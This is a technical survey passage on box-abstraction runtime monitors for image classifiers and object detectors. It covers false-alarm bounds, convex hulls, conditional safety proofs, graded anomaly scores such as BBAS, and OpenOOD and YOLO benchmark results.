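The earlier calculation for a single neuron's range extends to a whole box. Suppose a class's m training vectors and one fresh vector are independent and from the same distribution, and the monitor has one box per class. The box rejects the fresh vector only if that vector holds a record, meaning a value above or below all the others for some neuron. With d neurons there are 2d records, and the fresh vector holds each with probability at most 1/(m + 1). Therefore

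probability of a false alarm ≤ 2d / (m + 1).

For 40 neurons and 6,000 vectors, the bound is 1.3%. For 512 neurons and 5,000 vectors, it is 20%. The same argument works for other shapes if one counts their bounds:

| Monitor for one class | Vectors | Bound on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One box, 40 neurons | 6,000 | 1.3% |
| One box, 283 neurons | 6,000 | 9.4% |
| One octagon, 40 neurons | 6,000 | 53% |
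| One box, 512 neurons | 5,000 | 20% |

The true rate depends on how the neurons are related. For the 512 neurons in the last row, the average rate would be 18.5%, close to the bound, if they were all independent, and 0.04% if they always rose and fell together. Real layers lie in between. A lower bound of 0 on a ReLU neuron doesn't count towards the 2d, because the neuron's output can't fall below 0 and cause a false alarm.

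Clustering weakens the guarantee. If a designer divides the feature space into k regions in advance and fits one box in each, every region has its own 2d records, and the bound becomes 2dk / (m + 1). With 70 regions, 512 neurons and 5,000 vectors, the bound is about 14, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The k-means regions also depend on the vectors, so even this weaker bound doesn't apply to the standard monitor. A designer could restore it by finding the cluster centres on one half of the data, assigning the vectors in the other half to their nearest centres, and fitting the boxes to only those vectors.

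A designer can also estimate the false alarm rate for a particular dataset by leaving out each vector in turn and counting how often the box around the others fails to contain it. The toy network's first class has the vectors (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). Only the third lies inside the box around the other three, so the estimated rate is 75%, compared with a bound of 80%. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) proves that such estimates are accurate for any shape that rarely changes much when one or two points are left out. The theorem requires independent data but holds for any distribution.

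### Why the bound fails on the network's own training inputs

The bound depends on each of the m + 1 vectors being equally likely to be the fresh one. This is false for most monitors in practice, because the designer builds the boxes from the same inputs used to train the network, and training fitted the weights to those inputs but not to the fresh one. The CIFAR-10 networks of Henzinger and colleagues classified 99% of the training images correctly but as few as 71% of the test images. With such a large gap in accuracy, the activations for the two sets very likely differ at a late watched layer too. If the training vectors are packed more tightly than fresh ones, the false alarm rate can be well above the bound.

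Building the boxes from labelled data that the network never saw fixes this, and the original algorithm allows it. However, m is then smaller, so with 1,000 held-out images per class and 40 neurons, the bound rises from 1.3% to 8%.

A designer with held-out images may do better to build the boxes from the training data and count how many held-out images the monitor rejects. If it rejects 13 of 1,000, the true rejection rate is probably between 0.7% and 2.2%. Counting works for any shape and any clustering method, so it is more useful than the formula in most cases.

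Neither method helps if deployment conditions differ from those in the data. The Audi team took its images from one segment of the German A9 motorway, and a false alarm rate measured there may not hold on a city street. Images from a drive also aren't independent, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 6,000 of them may vary much less than 6,000 separate photographs.

### The textbook problem of learning a rectangle

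The bound is closely related to a standard exercise in learning theory, in which a learner uses labelled points to find an unknown rectangle that contains all the positive examples and no negative ones. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), following a textbook by Kearns and Vazirani, uses the tightest rectangle around the positive examples, which is how a monitor builds a box.

The proof places a strip of probability ε/4 along the inside of each of the true rectangle's four sides. If every strip contains at least one example, the learned rectangle reaches into all four, and the region it misses has probability at most ε. The chance that m examples all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/4)ᵐ. Adding up this chance for the four strips shows that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

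A homework sheet from the University of Washington (2026) has students repeat the argument in d dimensions, where there are 2d strips and the number becomes (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ). For 40 neurons, about 5,900 vectors are enough to be 95% sure that a box rejects at most 10% of ordinary inputs. The 10% limit is weaker than the 1.3% above, but it holds for at least 95% of training sets, while 1.3% is an average over training sets.

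*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) removes the logarithm of d, proving that tightest-fit learning needs only on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. The result covers every family of shapes in which the overlap of two members is also a member, such as boxes and octagons, with d replaced by a measure of the family's complexity.

The guarantee about acceptance doesn't carry over to monitors. In the exercise, the learned rectangle lies inside the true one, so every point it accepts is positive. There is no such true box for a monitor. Nothing ensures that the vectors of a class fill a box, or that the vectors of novel inputs stay out of it. The theory therefore limits false alarms but not misses.

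### Convex hulls

For convex hulls, the same counting gives an exact formula for the probability of a false alarm. A new vector lies outside the hull of m others exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all m + 1, so the probability is the expected number of corners of that larger hull divided by m + 1. *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices* (2021) traces this formula to Efron in 1965.

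At most 2d vectors are needed to set a box's bounds, however large m is, but a hull can have any number of corners. If all the vectors lie on a sphere, every one of them is a corner, and the hull rejects every fresh vector no matter how much data it was built from.

In low dimensions, a convex hull's false alarm rate can be estimated from the fraction of points that are its corners. Chatterjee and colleagues drew 100 random points from a rectangle with an area of 8. Their hull had 15 corners, so the estimated rate was 15%. The hull's area was 7.27, so the true rate was 9%. They prove that the mean squared error of this estimate is at most (6d + 7)/n for n points in d dimensions. With 5,000 points, the typical error is at most 12 percentage points in 10 dimensions and 78 in 512 dimensions, so the theorem is of little use for large layers.

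Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in more than about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull of a realistic training set. They also tested the features of a ResNet-18 that had been trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. They picked a few of its 512 feature coordinates at random and measured how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images:

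| Coordinates | MNIST | CIFAR | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

These are hulls of the whole training set. The hull of a single class lies inside the hull of all classes, so a per-class monitor would reject at least as many images.

The network hadn't trained on CIFAR, so the bound for boxes applies if the CIFAR training and test images come from the same distribution. A single box around the same 50,000 vectors in 30 dimensions would then reject at most 0.12% of new images on average, whereas the hull rejected essentially all of them.

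*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022) correctly objects that images often lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. But new points on such a surface can still fall outside the hull, as Balestriero and colleagues found when they tested points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions. The chance that a new point falls inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. A designer can reduce that dimension by keeping only a few principal components, but the monitor then ignores anything unusual in the others.

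Image classifiers are often right about images outside the hull, so a rejection by a tight hull in a large layer gives almost no information about whether the classifier is right.

### Proofs that hold inside the box

Acceptance does prove something when a designer has already verified the network on the whole box. In the Audi work, Cheng and colleagues ruled out certain dangerous outputs in two steps:

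1. Before deployment, a solver proves that no vector in the box leads to a dangerous output. It has to analyse only the layers after the watched one.
2. At runtime, the monitor checks that the actual feature vector lies in the box.

Suppose the watched layer has the box [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51], and the network's steering output is v₁ − 2v₂, where a positive value means left. The output is largest at the corner where v₁ is highest and v₂ is lowest, and there it equals 0.52 − 2 × 0.45 = −0.38. The output is negative throughout the box, so the car never steers left while the monitor accepts. If there are further ReLU layers, checking one corner isn't enough. The Audi team used a solver that also considers whether each later neuron is on or off.

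This guarantee holds for any input whose vector lies in the box, including novel inputs, noise and images that an attacker has designed. Unlike the false alarm bounds, it needs no assumption about the distribution.

The box in the proof must be the one the monitor checks. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues widen each interval by a small margin and verify the wider box. In the steering example, a margin of δ raises the largest possible output to −0.38 + 3δ, so the proof holds for any margin below about 0.127. A larger margin would prevent more false alarms, but the proof would no longer hold.

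Even the tight box can be too coarse for a proof. The toy classifier has the same box for its first class, and it predicts that class when v₁ − 0.6v₂ is positive. At the corner (0.3, 0.51) this is −0.006, so a solver can't prove that the network predicts the first class throughout the box. In the training vectors, v₁ − v₂ was never below −0.15. If the monitor also checks this bound, the smallest value of v₁ − 0.6v₂ rises to 0.03, and the proof succeeds. This is why the Audi team recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

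The conditional proof doesn't cover inputs that the monitor rejects, so the car needs another safe way to act on them. The false alarm rate determines how often it will need this fallback. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the output for an accepted input is correct. In the steering example, it guarantees that the car won't steer left on an accepted input, even if the car needs to.

The guarantee has a further gap if the property depends on what the image shows, as in the Audi team's proof about roads that bend right. No formula can express "the road bends right" in terms of pixels, so they trained a second classifier to recognise it from the watched layer and restricted the proof to vectors that this classifier labels as right bends. If the classifier misses a bend, the proof doesn't cover that image, even if its vector lies in the box. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability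 that an image shows a bend and the classifier misses it, and reduce the claim to a statistical one that holds with probability 1 − γ. If 30% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses 5% of those, γ is 1.5%. Estimating γ requires labelled images that represent the roads the car will drive on, so this part of the guarantee depends on the data, as the false alarm rate does.

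## How can the yes-or-no box test be turned into a graded score?

A box monitor raises the same alarm for a vector just outside a box as for one far from it. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish false alarms near the border, which a larger box would prevent, from those far outside, which they attribute to insufficient training. A graded score measures how far outside the box a vector is, so a designer can choose how much deviation to accept.

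### Growing the box until it contains the vector

One simple score is the factor γ by which a box has to grow, in equal proportion on every side, before it contains the vector. If a box has the centre c and half-widths rᵢ, then

γ = maxᵢ |vᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ − 1.

The toy network's first class has the box [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51], with centre (0.41, 0.48) and half-widths 0.11 and 0.03. For the rejected vector (0.2, 0.24), the ratios of distance from the centre to half-width are 0.21/0.11 = 1.9 and 0.24/0.03 = 8, so γ = 7 and the box would have to be eight times as wide in each dimension to contain the vector. For (0.45, 0.512), which is just above the box, the larger ratio is 0.032/0.03 = 1.07, so γ is only 0.07. If a class has several boxes, the score is the smallest γ.

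Henzinger and colleagues tried this on MNIST with five known and five unknown digits. Enlarging the boxes by γ = 0.09, which almost certainly means by 9%, removed every false alarm. Their paper defines γ as the ratio itself, which is never below 1 for a vector outside the box, but the axis of the same plot in their slides starts at 0.

They read this value off the test images, which is less of a problem because the test set is large, with about 5,100 images of the five known digits. If a new image comes from the same source, the chance that it needs a larger γ than all of them is about 1 in 5,100. It matters more how many novel digits the enlarged boxes still catch, which the paper plots without giving a number.

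The weakness of γ is that it depends on a single neuron. If a neuron stayed between 0 and 0.001 in training, a new value of 0.003 gives a γ of 4, even if hundreds of other neurons are well inside their intervals. If the neuron never varied in training, any other value makes γ infinite.

### A threshold that learns from corrections

Lukina and colleagues built a monitor that uses almost the same score. They divide each neuron's distance from the *cluster's* centre by the box's half-width, take the largest result, and reject the input if it exceeds the predicted class's threshold, which starts at 1.

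This monitor can reject its own training inputs because the cluster's centre need not be the middle of the box. The four training vectors of the toy network's first class have the mean (0.4, 0.48). On the first neuron, the training vector (0.52, 0.48) is 0.12 from the mean, while the box's half-width is 0.11. The score is therefore 0.12/0.11 = 1.09, so a threshold of 1 rejects the vector.

The threshold rises when a person overrules too many warnings. If the old threshold is 1 and a wrongly rejected input has a score of 1.5, the new threshold is 1 + 0.5 × s\*/s, where s is the number of examples of the class collected so far and s\* is the number the system needs to learn a new class. Because s grows, later corrections move the threshold less than earlier ones.

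On MNIST, 81% of this monitor's warnings were correct, compared with 60% for the yes-or-no boxes. It also did better on Fashion-MNIST (74% to 54%), CIFAR-10 (75% to 61%) and EMNIST (81% to 71%), but slightly worse on traffic signs (67% to 70%).

It's hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from the score, because only the graded monitor could adjust to a person's corrections. In a separate test on MNIST, the moving threshold and a principal component transformation both improved precision. Precision also doesn't measure misses, and on EMNIST the system learned only 42 of the 47 classes with the graded monitor, compared with all 47 with the yes-or-no boxes.

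### Adding up deviations over many ranges

A score can instead add up deviations over all monitored values, so no single neuron decides the result. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, did this with correlations between channels. For each pair of channels in a layer, they multiplied the two values at every position in the image and added up the products. The sum is large if both channels respond strongly in the same places. They also repeated this with the values raised to higher powers, up to the tenth, to give strong responses more weight.

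For each class, the method records the minimum and maximum of every such sum over the training images. If a new image's value is outside this range, its deviation is the distance to the nearest bound, divided by the absolute value of that bound. The method adds up the deviations within each layer and divides each total by its average on held-out images so that large layers don't dominate.

This method was effectively a box with a graded score, though it wasn't called that, but it used one box per class and no clusters. In later tests on networks trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 95.55% for photographs of house numbers but only 46.38%, worse than guessing, for photographs of places.

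*RangeAD* (2026) counts how many neurons are outside their normal intervals. To set each interval, it cuts off a small share σ of the clean data at each end instead of using the minimum and maximum. This makes the intervals less sensitive to outliers, but ordinary inputs regularly fall outside some of them. With 1,000 neurons and σ = 1%, a clean input falls outside about 20 intervals on average.

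### What to measure in a convolutional layer

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring* (BBAS), by Yahiaoui and colleagues, combines per-cluster boxes with a count or sum of deviations. It also extends the boxes to convolutional layers, where a box around every value would be impractical. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR images has 512 channels with 4 × 4 positions each, or 8,192 values. Shifting an object slightly within the image also shifts its activations, so many values could leave their intervals even though the object is the same.

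BBAS therefore replaces each channel's values, taken before ReLU, with their minimum, their maximum and the fraction that are positive (the *activation fraction*). For a channel with the four values −1, 0.5, 2 and −0.2, these are −1, 2 and 0.5. This reduces the layer's 8,192 values to 1,536. The summaries don't record where in the image the values occur, so the monitor can't detect an image that is unusual only because familiar parts are in the wrong places, unless this changes how strongly or how widely the channels respond.

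BBAS then normalises each layer's vector of minima, its vector of maxima, and the penultimate layer's feature vector by dividing each by its length. It leaves the activation fractions unchanged because they are already between 0 and 1. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite evidence that such normalisation improves distance-based detectors for images.

Normalisation removes information about a feature vector's length. In the toy network, the inputs (0.5, 0.6) and (50, 60) have the feature vectors (0.38, 0.51) and (38, 51). Dividing each vector by its length turns both into about (0.60, 0.80). A monitor on the normalised vectors would therefore accept the second input, which the plain box easily rejects. Real networks usually add constants in each layer, so scaling an input rarely scales its features by exactly the same factor. But a designer who expects unusually strong activations should probably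 monitor the length as well.

### Exceedance count and exceedance distance

For a new image, BBAS compares the whole list of measurements with every box of the predicted class. The *exceedance count* of a box is the number of measurements outside its intervals. The *exceedance distance* is the sum of the distances from these measurements to the nearest ends of their intervals. In both cases, the image's score is the smallest result over all the boxes of the class, so it is 0 if at least one box contains the whole list.

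The two scores can prefer different boxes. Suppose the vector is (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) and the class has these two boxes:

| | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| First interval | [0.4, 0.7] | [0.6, 0.9] |
| Second interval | [0.5, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.5] |
| Third interval | [0.1, 0.4] | [0.7, 1.0] |
| Distances outside | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 |
| Exceedance count | 1 | 2 |
| Exceedance distance | 0.5 | 0.2 |
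| γ | 3.33 | 0.67 |

The vector fits box A better by the count, which is 1 because only one measurement is outside the box. It fits box B better by both the distance and γ. The distance is only 0.2 because both violations are small.

A count limits the influence of any one measurement, but it treats tiny and huge violations alike. The distance reflects the size of a violation, but it adds up measurements that have different scales. After normalisation, a typical entry in a list of 512 values is about 0.04, while activation fractions can be anywhere between 0 and 1. BBAS doesn't divide the distances by the widths of the intervals, so the fractions probably contribute most of the sum. The far-OOD results fit this explanation. Boxes on the fractions alone did better than boxes on the full set of measurements on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. The distance also did better than the count on CIFAR-10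 and worse on CIFAR-100.

Two layers of 512 channels and a penultimate layer of 512 neurons give 3,584 measurements, so many that the score has to be graded. As calculated earlier, a new value has a 2.8% chance of falling outside the range of 71 others. An ordinary image would therefore violate about 100 intervals of a box around 71 random images of its class. The actual number should be lower, because real clusters contain similar images and the score uses the best box, but a yes-or-no check would still reject nearly every ordinary image. A graded monitor can learn to treat a few dozen violations as normal and 500 as abnormal.

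The extra measurements also take memory. Storing the 700 boxes for CIFAR-10 takes about 5 million numbers, seven times as many as for the penultimate layer alone, but a fifth of what a nearest-neighbour detector on that layer stores.

### Averaging over the classes

Both scores rely on the predicted class, which may be little more than a guess if the network is torn between several. The aggregated version of BBAS computes a score for every class and averages these scores, weighted by the network's softmax probabilities:

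aggregated score = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + p_K s_K.

Suppose the exceedance count is 1 for the predicted class and 3 for the only other class. If the network gives the two classes probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the aggregated score is 1.04. If it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 1.90. Yahiaoui and colleagues interpret the aggregated score as the expected anomaly score when the true class is unknown.

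The formula can also be read as a mixture of a box score and a softmax score. If the predicted class has probability p and score A, and all other classes have score B, the average is A + (1 − p)(B − A). The second term grows as the network becomes less confident. Henzinger and colleagues found no clearly better way to combine their yes-or-no boxes with a softmax threshold, but here the combination often helps. With the count, aggregation raised far-OOD AUROC from 91.83% to 95.11% on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where the network is usually confident.

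Aggregation has two drawbacks. A training image that lies in its own box now scores exactly 0 only if the network is certain of its class or the image also fits the boxes of every other class. The monitor also has to check the boxes of all classes, which on CIFAR-100 means up to 100 times as many comparisons. The 0.8 seconds reported earlier for CIFAR-100 doesn't include aggregation. Skipping classes with a negligible probability should avoid most of the extra work.

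### Results on OpenOOD

Yahiaoui and colleagues tested BBAS on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that tests every detector on the same trained networks and images. In *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD images differ from the training data only in what they show, while far-OOD images also look obviously different. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), every near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the training data, such as CIFAR-100 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. This version also keeps the OOD images for training, tuning and testing separate.

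For the CIFAR networks, the far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places. The near-OOD images come from the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The two ImageNet tests use plants, textures and varied web photographs as far-OOD images, and two collections of harder photographs as near-OOD images.

The table shows average AUROC in percent for both aggregated scores. The networks are ResNet-18s, except for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K.

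| Test | BBAS count | BBAS distance | Nearest neighbours | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, far | 94.50 | 95.08 | 92.96 | 93.48 (VIM) |
| CIFAR-100, far | 88.65 | 87.55 | 82.40 | 82.92 (RMDS) |
| ImageNet-200, far | 94.83 | 95.07 | 93.16 | 93.98 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K, far | 95.11 | 95.13 | 90.18 | 96.53 (SCALE) |
| CIFAR-10, near | 90.74 | 90.76 | 90.64 | 90.64 (nearest neighbours) |
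| CIFAR-100, near | 79.96 | 80.26 | 80.18 | 81.31 (GEN) |
| ImageNet-200, near | 83.58 | 84.09 | 81.57 | 84.84 (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K, near | 78.60 | 77.90 | 71.10 | 81.36 (SCALE) |

VIM combines the network's outputs with the feature vector's distance from the main directions of the training data. RMDS measures distances from class averages, SCALE rescales activations at runtime, and GEN uses only the softmax probabilities.

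BBAS did best on far-OOD images, where it led on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100 it beat every competitor by more than five percentage points, because of its results on digits, house numbers and textures. On photographs of places, its AUROC with the count was 81.46%, below RMDS's 83.40%.

The near-OOD results are weaker. BBAS's lead on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between training runs, and other methods did better on the remaining three datasets. On CIFAR-100, the simplest baseline, which uses the highest softmax probability as the score, has an AUROC of 80.27%, almost the same as the best BBAS result. The BBAS count from the boxes alone, without aggregation, reached only 77.45%.

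A monitor with a good AUROC can still make many errors. On CIFAR-100, the count's average FPR95 for far-OOD images was 42%. The paper doesn't specify which class is positive, but its decision rule outputs 1 for OOD inputs. If OOD inputs are the positives, a monitor that catches 95% of the far-OOD images would also reject about 42% of the ordinary ones.

Yahiaoui and colleagues took the competing methods' results from the OpenOOD leaderboard and the original papers instead of rerunning the methods. Results from these sources may not always be comparable. For CIFAR-10, the paper lists SCALE at 98.72% on house numbers, 94.97% on textures and 91.74% on places, but its far-OOD average is given as 86.39%. That average would be right only if SCALE scored about 60% on digits, the fourth dataset, so the figures may well come from different networks.

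BBAS also works on vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. On these networks it needed no channel summaries and used the last block's output for both the clusters and the boxes. On ImageNet-1K, the aggregated count had the best near-OOD score of the methods compared on both transformers tested, with 82.33% on ViT-B/16, against 80.09% for RMDS, and 83.02% on Swin-T, against 78.97% for GEN. On far-OOD images it scored slightly below VIM on both. The comparison has no transformer results for SCALE, the strongest competitor on the ResNet-50.

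### Earlier layers help with far-OOD images only

Most of the far-OOD advantage comes from the convolutional layers. Yahiaoui and colleagues started with the penultimate layer and added convolutional layers one by one, from the last backwards. They used the count without aggregation:

| Layers watched | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.52 | 90.04 | 83.48 | 79.62 |
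| + last 1 | 92.94 | 90.25 | 84.74 | 77.73 |
| + last 2 (default) | 94.47 | 90.67 | 88.03 | 77.45 |
| + last 3 | 95.24 | 90.75 | 90.01 | 77.05 |
| + last 4 | 95.45 | 90.68 | 89.91 | 76.21 |

Earlier layers respond to edges, colours and small textures. A handwritten digit differs from a CIFAR photograph in all of these, but a photograph of an unfamiliar animal may not. For near-OOD images, the additional intervals mostly add violations unrelated to novelty. The count weights every measurement equally, so these violations can outnumber the useful ones. With two convolutional layers of 512 channels, the penultimate layer supplies only a seventh of the measurements. Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest weighting the intervals as future work, and this seems a natural place to try it.

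The choice of measurements involves a similar trade-off. Boxes on the activation fractions alone had the best far-OOD result on CIFAR-10 (95.83%) but the worst near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 (72.06%). The default combination was best in two of the four columns and had no very poor results.

The paper doesn't use OpenOOD's tuning images, and its default isn't the highest-scoring setting, so the method probably wasn't fitted closely to the benchmark. However, the paper uses two convolutional layers for the CIFAR networks and only one for ImageNet, without explaining the difference.

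On the penultimate layer alone, boxes performed about as well as nearest neighbours. They were slightly worse in three of the four comparisons and about one point better for far-OOD images on CIFAR-100. This suggests that BBAS beats the nearest-neighbour detector mainly because it uses more layers. A nearest-neighbour detector that used the same channel summaries might improve as much, but the paper doesn't test one.

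BBAS doesn't test the original yes-or-no box monitor either. The closest setting is the first row of the table, but it uses a graded score, normalised features and a different clustering method. The authors say that a hard decision complicates comparison with other detectors, but the difficulty is small, because a yes-or-no monitor with detection rate D and false alarm rate F has an AUROC of ½ + (D − F)/2 if ties count as half. A monitor that catches 60% of OOD images and raises false alarms on 10% of ordinary ones would have an AUROC of 75%. Testing a yes-or-no check on BBAS's own boxes would have required no new boxes, since the check is the unaggregated count with a threshold of 0.

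### Choosing the threshold

Computing AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but a deployed monitor needs one. The BBAS paper defines a threshold but doesn't explain how to set it. The training images don't help, because every image used to build a box has an unaggregated score of 0. A threshold fitted to these images would also be 0, which gives the yes-or-no monitor again.

Sastry and Oore set their threshold so that 95% of the ordinary test images score below it. If a designer instead has 999 separate held-out images and uses their 50th-highest score as the threshold, a new image from the same source is guaranteed to have at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee holds for any score and any set of boxes, so it avoids the problem that clustering caused for the bounds in the previous section. But it limits only the overall false-alarm rate. The rate may be much higher than 5% for a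 class with small or untypical clusters, which is a reason to set a threshold for each class, as Lukina and colleagues do.

With any threshold above 0, the monitor can accept vectors outside every box, so a safety proof for the boxes no longer covers every accepted input. Whether a designer can extend the proof depends on the score. In the steering example, the network's output, v₁ − 2v₂, must stay negative, and its largest value on the box [0.3, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] is −0.38.

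- If the box grows by a factor γ, the largest output becomes −0.38 + 0.17γ. The proof holds for any γ below about 2.2, so an enlargement of 9% is easily safe.
- If the monitor accepts an exceedance distance of up to t, the worst case is that v₂ is too low by the whole of t. The largest output is then −0.38 + 2t, and the proof holds for any t below 0.19.
- If the monitor accepts an exceedance count of 1, one of the two values can be anything at all. A large enough v₁ makes the output positive, so no proof is possible.

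The aggregated scores are harder still to use in a proof, because the set of accepted vectors also depends on the softmax probabilities.

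## How are box monitors attached to object detectors, and how well do they work there?

An object detector draws a rectangle, called a *bounding box*, around each object it finds in an image, and gives the object a class and a confidence. Bounding boxes are different from a monitor's boxes, which are products of intervals in feature space. One image can show a car and a pedestrian that the detector labels correctly and a camel that it labels as a horse, so a monitor has to accept or reject each object separately.

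### A feature vector for each object

Faster R-CNN is a *two-stage* detector. The first stage scores many candidate regions by how likely they are to contain an object of any kind, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The second stage pools the image features inside each remaining region into a small fixed-size grid, runs them through two fully connected layers called fc1 and fc2, and computes a probability for every class. Each region has its own fc2 activations, so a monitor can use them as it would use activations from a late layer of a classifier.

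YOLO is a family of *one-stage* detectors, which predict bounding boxes and classes directly from feature maps of the whole image, without a separate search for candidates. No layer outputs a separate feature vector for each object, so the monitor has to build one from the maps. It can take the values at the map position that produced the prediction, or pool the values inside the predicted bounding box.

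Unlike ordinary classifiers, detectors can also treat part of an image as belonging to none of their classes. Most of an image is background, and detectors are trained to report nothing there. But they learn this only from the backgrounds in their training images. If those backgrounds contain no camels, the detector has not been trained to treat a camel as background.

A monitor checks only the objects that the detector reports, so if the detector treats a pedestrian as background, the monitor gives no warning. False alarms are also more of a nuisance because each image can have many detections. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) counted nearly 200,000 predictions on 10,000 images from BDD100K, a set of driving scenes. With about 20 predictions per image, a monitor that wrongly rejects 5% of them raises one false alarm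 per image on average. If the errors were independent, about 64% of the images would have at least one false alarm.

### BAM on Faster R-CNN

Several of the same researchers had earlier attached per-class boxes to Faster R-CNN in *BAM* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024). The name stands for "box abstraction monitors", and the method leaves the detector unchanged. It works as follows:

1. The detector processes the training images, and the monitor records the fc2 vector of each object.
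2. The monitor groups the vectors by class and divides each class into clusters.
3. It fits a box to each cluster and enlarges it.
4. At runtime, it checks each detection's vector against the boxes of the predicted class. If no box contains the vector, the monitor changes that detection's label to "OoD" and leaves the other detections in the image alone.

Selecting training vectors is harder for an object detector than for a classifier, where a correct label is enough. A detection can have the right class but a bounding box that covers only half the car and a lot of road. Placement is usually measured by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true bounding boxes divided by the total area they cover. Two squares of 10 × 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by 5, share 50 pixels and cover 150, so their IoU is 0.33. If vectors from badly placed detections enter a cluster,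 they can stretch the cluster's monitor box, which is used in every later check.

Enlarging the boxes matters more here than for small digit classifiers, because fc2 normally has 1,024 neurons and a single out-of-range value causes a rejection. One can also measure FPR95 by enlarging the boxes until they contain 95% of the ID detections, then counting how many detections on OOD images also fall inside.

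### The case against one round cluster per class

BAM's main competitor was VOS (virtual outlier synthesis), which fits a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class and so assumes that each class forms a single round or elliptical cloud. It samples artificial outliers from the low-probability edges of these Gaussians and retrains the detector to distinguish them from real objects.

*BAM* argues that a single Gaussian is too simple a shape for many classes. Suppose a neuron is near 0 for cars seen from the side and near 10 for cars seen from the front, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups has its centre at 5 and a standard deviation of about 5.1. A novel object with the value 5 therefore looks like the most typical car, although no training car had a value near 5. Two boxes, say [−2, 2] and [8, 12], exclude it. A union of boxes doesn't have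 to be convex, so it can fit a class that forms several groups.

The argument is geometrically sound, but it depends on how a class's vectors are arranged, which differs between layers. A 2026 result discussed below shows that a score using one centre per class can do very well on an earlier layer.

*BAM* reports a considerably better FPR95 than VOS, without retraining. It doesn't report AUROC, which makes its results hard to compare with later ones. FPR95 describes a detector at only one threshold, which depends on the most unusual 5% of the ID detections, so a method with a good FPR95 can still be worse than another at most other thresholds.

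The reported running times don't agree. The introduction gives the added time as 1.65%, while the results give 0.3 milliseconds per image on KITTI, another set of driving scenes, and 9 milliseconds on BDD100K. The percentage is plausible for KITTI, where it implies that the detector takes about 18 milliseconds per image. On BDD100K it would imply more than half a second, which is too slow for a car, so the percentage probably doesn't apply there. An extra 9 milliseconds would still be short enough for a camera that takes ten images a second.

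### Boxes on YOLO

In an exploratory study in 2024, He, Wu and Bensalem applied the box monitor and several methods from image classification to YOLO. Wu and colleagues later contradicted themselves in summarising that study, writing in one passage that the filters do substantially worse on YOLO than on Faster R-CNN, and in another that they do considerably better but are still "far from satisfactory".

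The newer results are clearer. Wu and colleagues compared seven filters on a YOLO trained on PASCAL-VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 classes, and used images from the OpenImages collection as OOD inputs:

| Filter | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| BAM | 53.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 53.8% |
| SCALE | 68.0% |
| Highest softmax probability | 71.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.6% |
| Highest raw output | 92.2% |
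| Energy | 93.1% |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector is from a class's mean, accounting for how much the vectors vary in each direction. Energy is a score computed from all the class outputs. BAM did best of the seven methods, but it still accepted more than half of the detections on OOD images. Mahalanobis distance and the methods that use only the class outputs did much worse than the two that compare a vector with local groups of training vectors. This supports BAM's argument about round clusters, at least for the features used here.

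### Intervals that leave out extreme values

The Gaussian monitor of Hashemi and colleagues also works on object detectors. Its intervals leave out the most extreme training values, so badly placed or mislabelled training objects affect it less than they affect box monitors.

For example, suppose a neuron has 999 training values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one stray value of 8 from a bounding box around the wrong object. The box monitor's interval for this neuron is [0, 8]. The mean is about 0.51 and the standard deviation about 0.37, so an interval of two standard deviations on each side of the mean runs from −0.24 to 1.25. A new value of 4 is inside the monitor's interval but far outside the one based on standard deviations.

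This monitor needs a threshold for how many violations to tolerate. On detectors, a program can set it automatically using the monitor's scores for ordinary objects. Clustering also gives boxes some protection from stray vectors, since a stray vector may end up in a small cluster and leave the others unaffected. But the monitor then has a box around that vector and will accept novel objects whose vectors fall inside it.

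### Known objects in the OOD images

The usual test for these filters comes from the VOS paper. It counts every detection on an "OOD image" as an error unless the filter rejects it. This is correct only if the image contains no object of a known class, and Wu and colleagues found that many of the images contain one. One supposedly OOD image, for example, shows ordinary cars. If the detector finds one of these cars and the filter accepts it, the test counts an error even though both worked properly, so a better detector, which finds more of the cars, gets a worse score.

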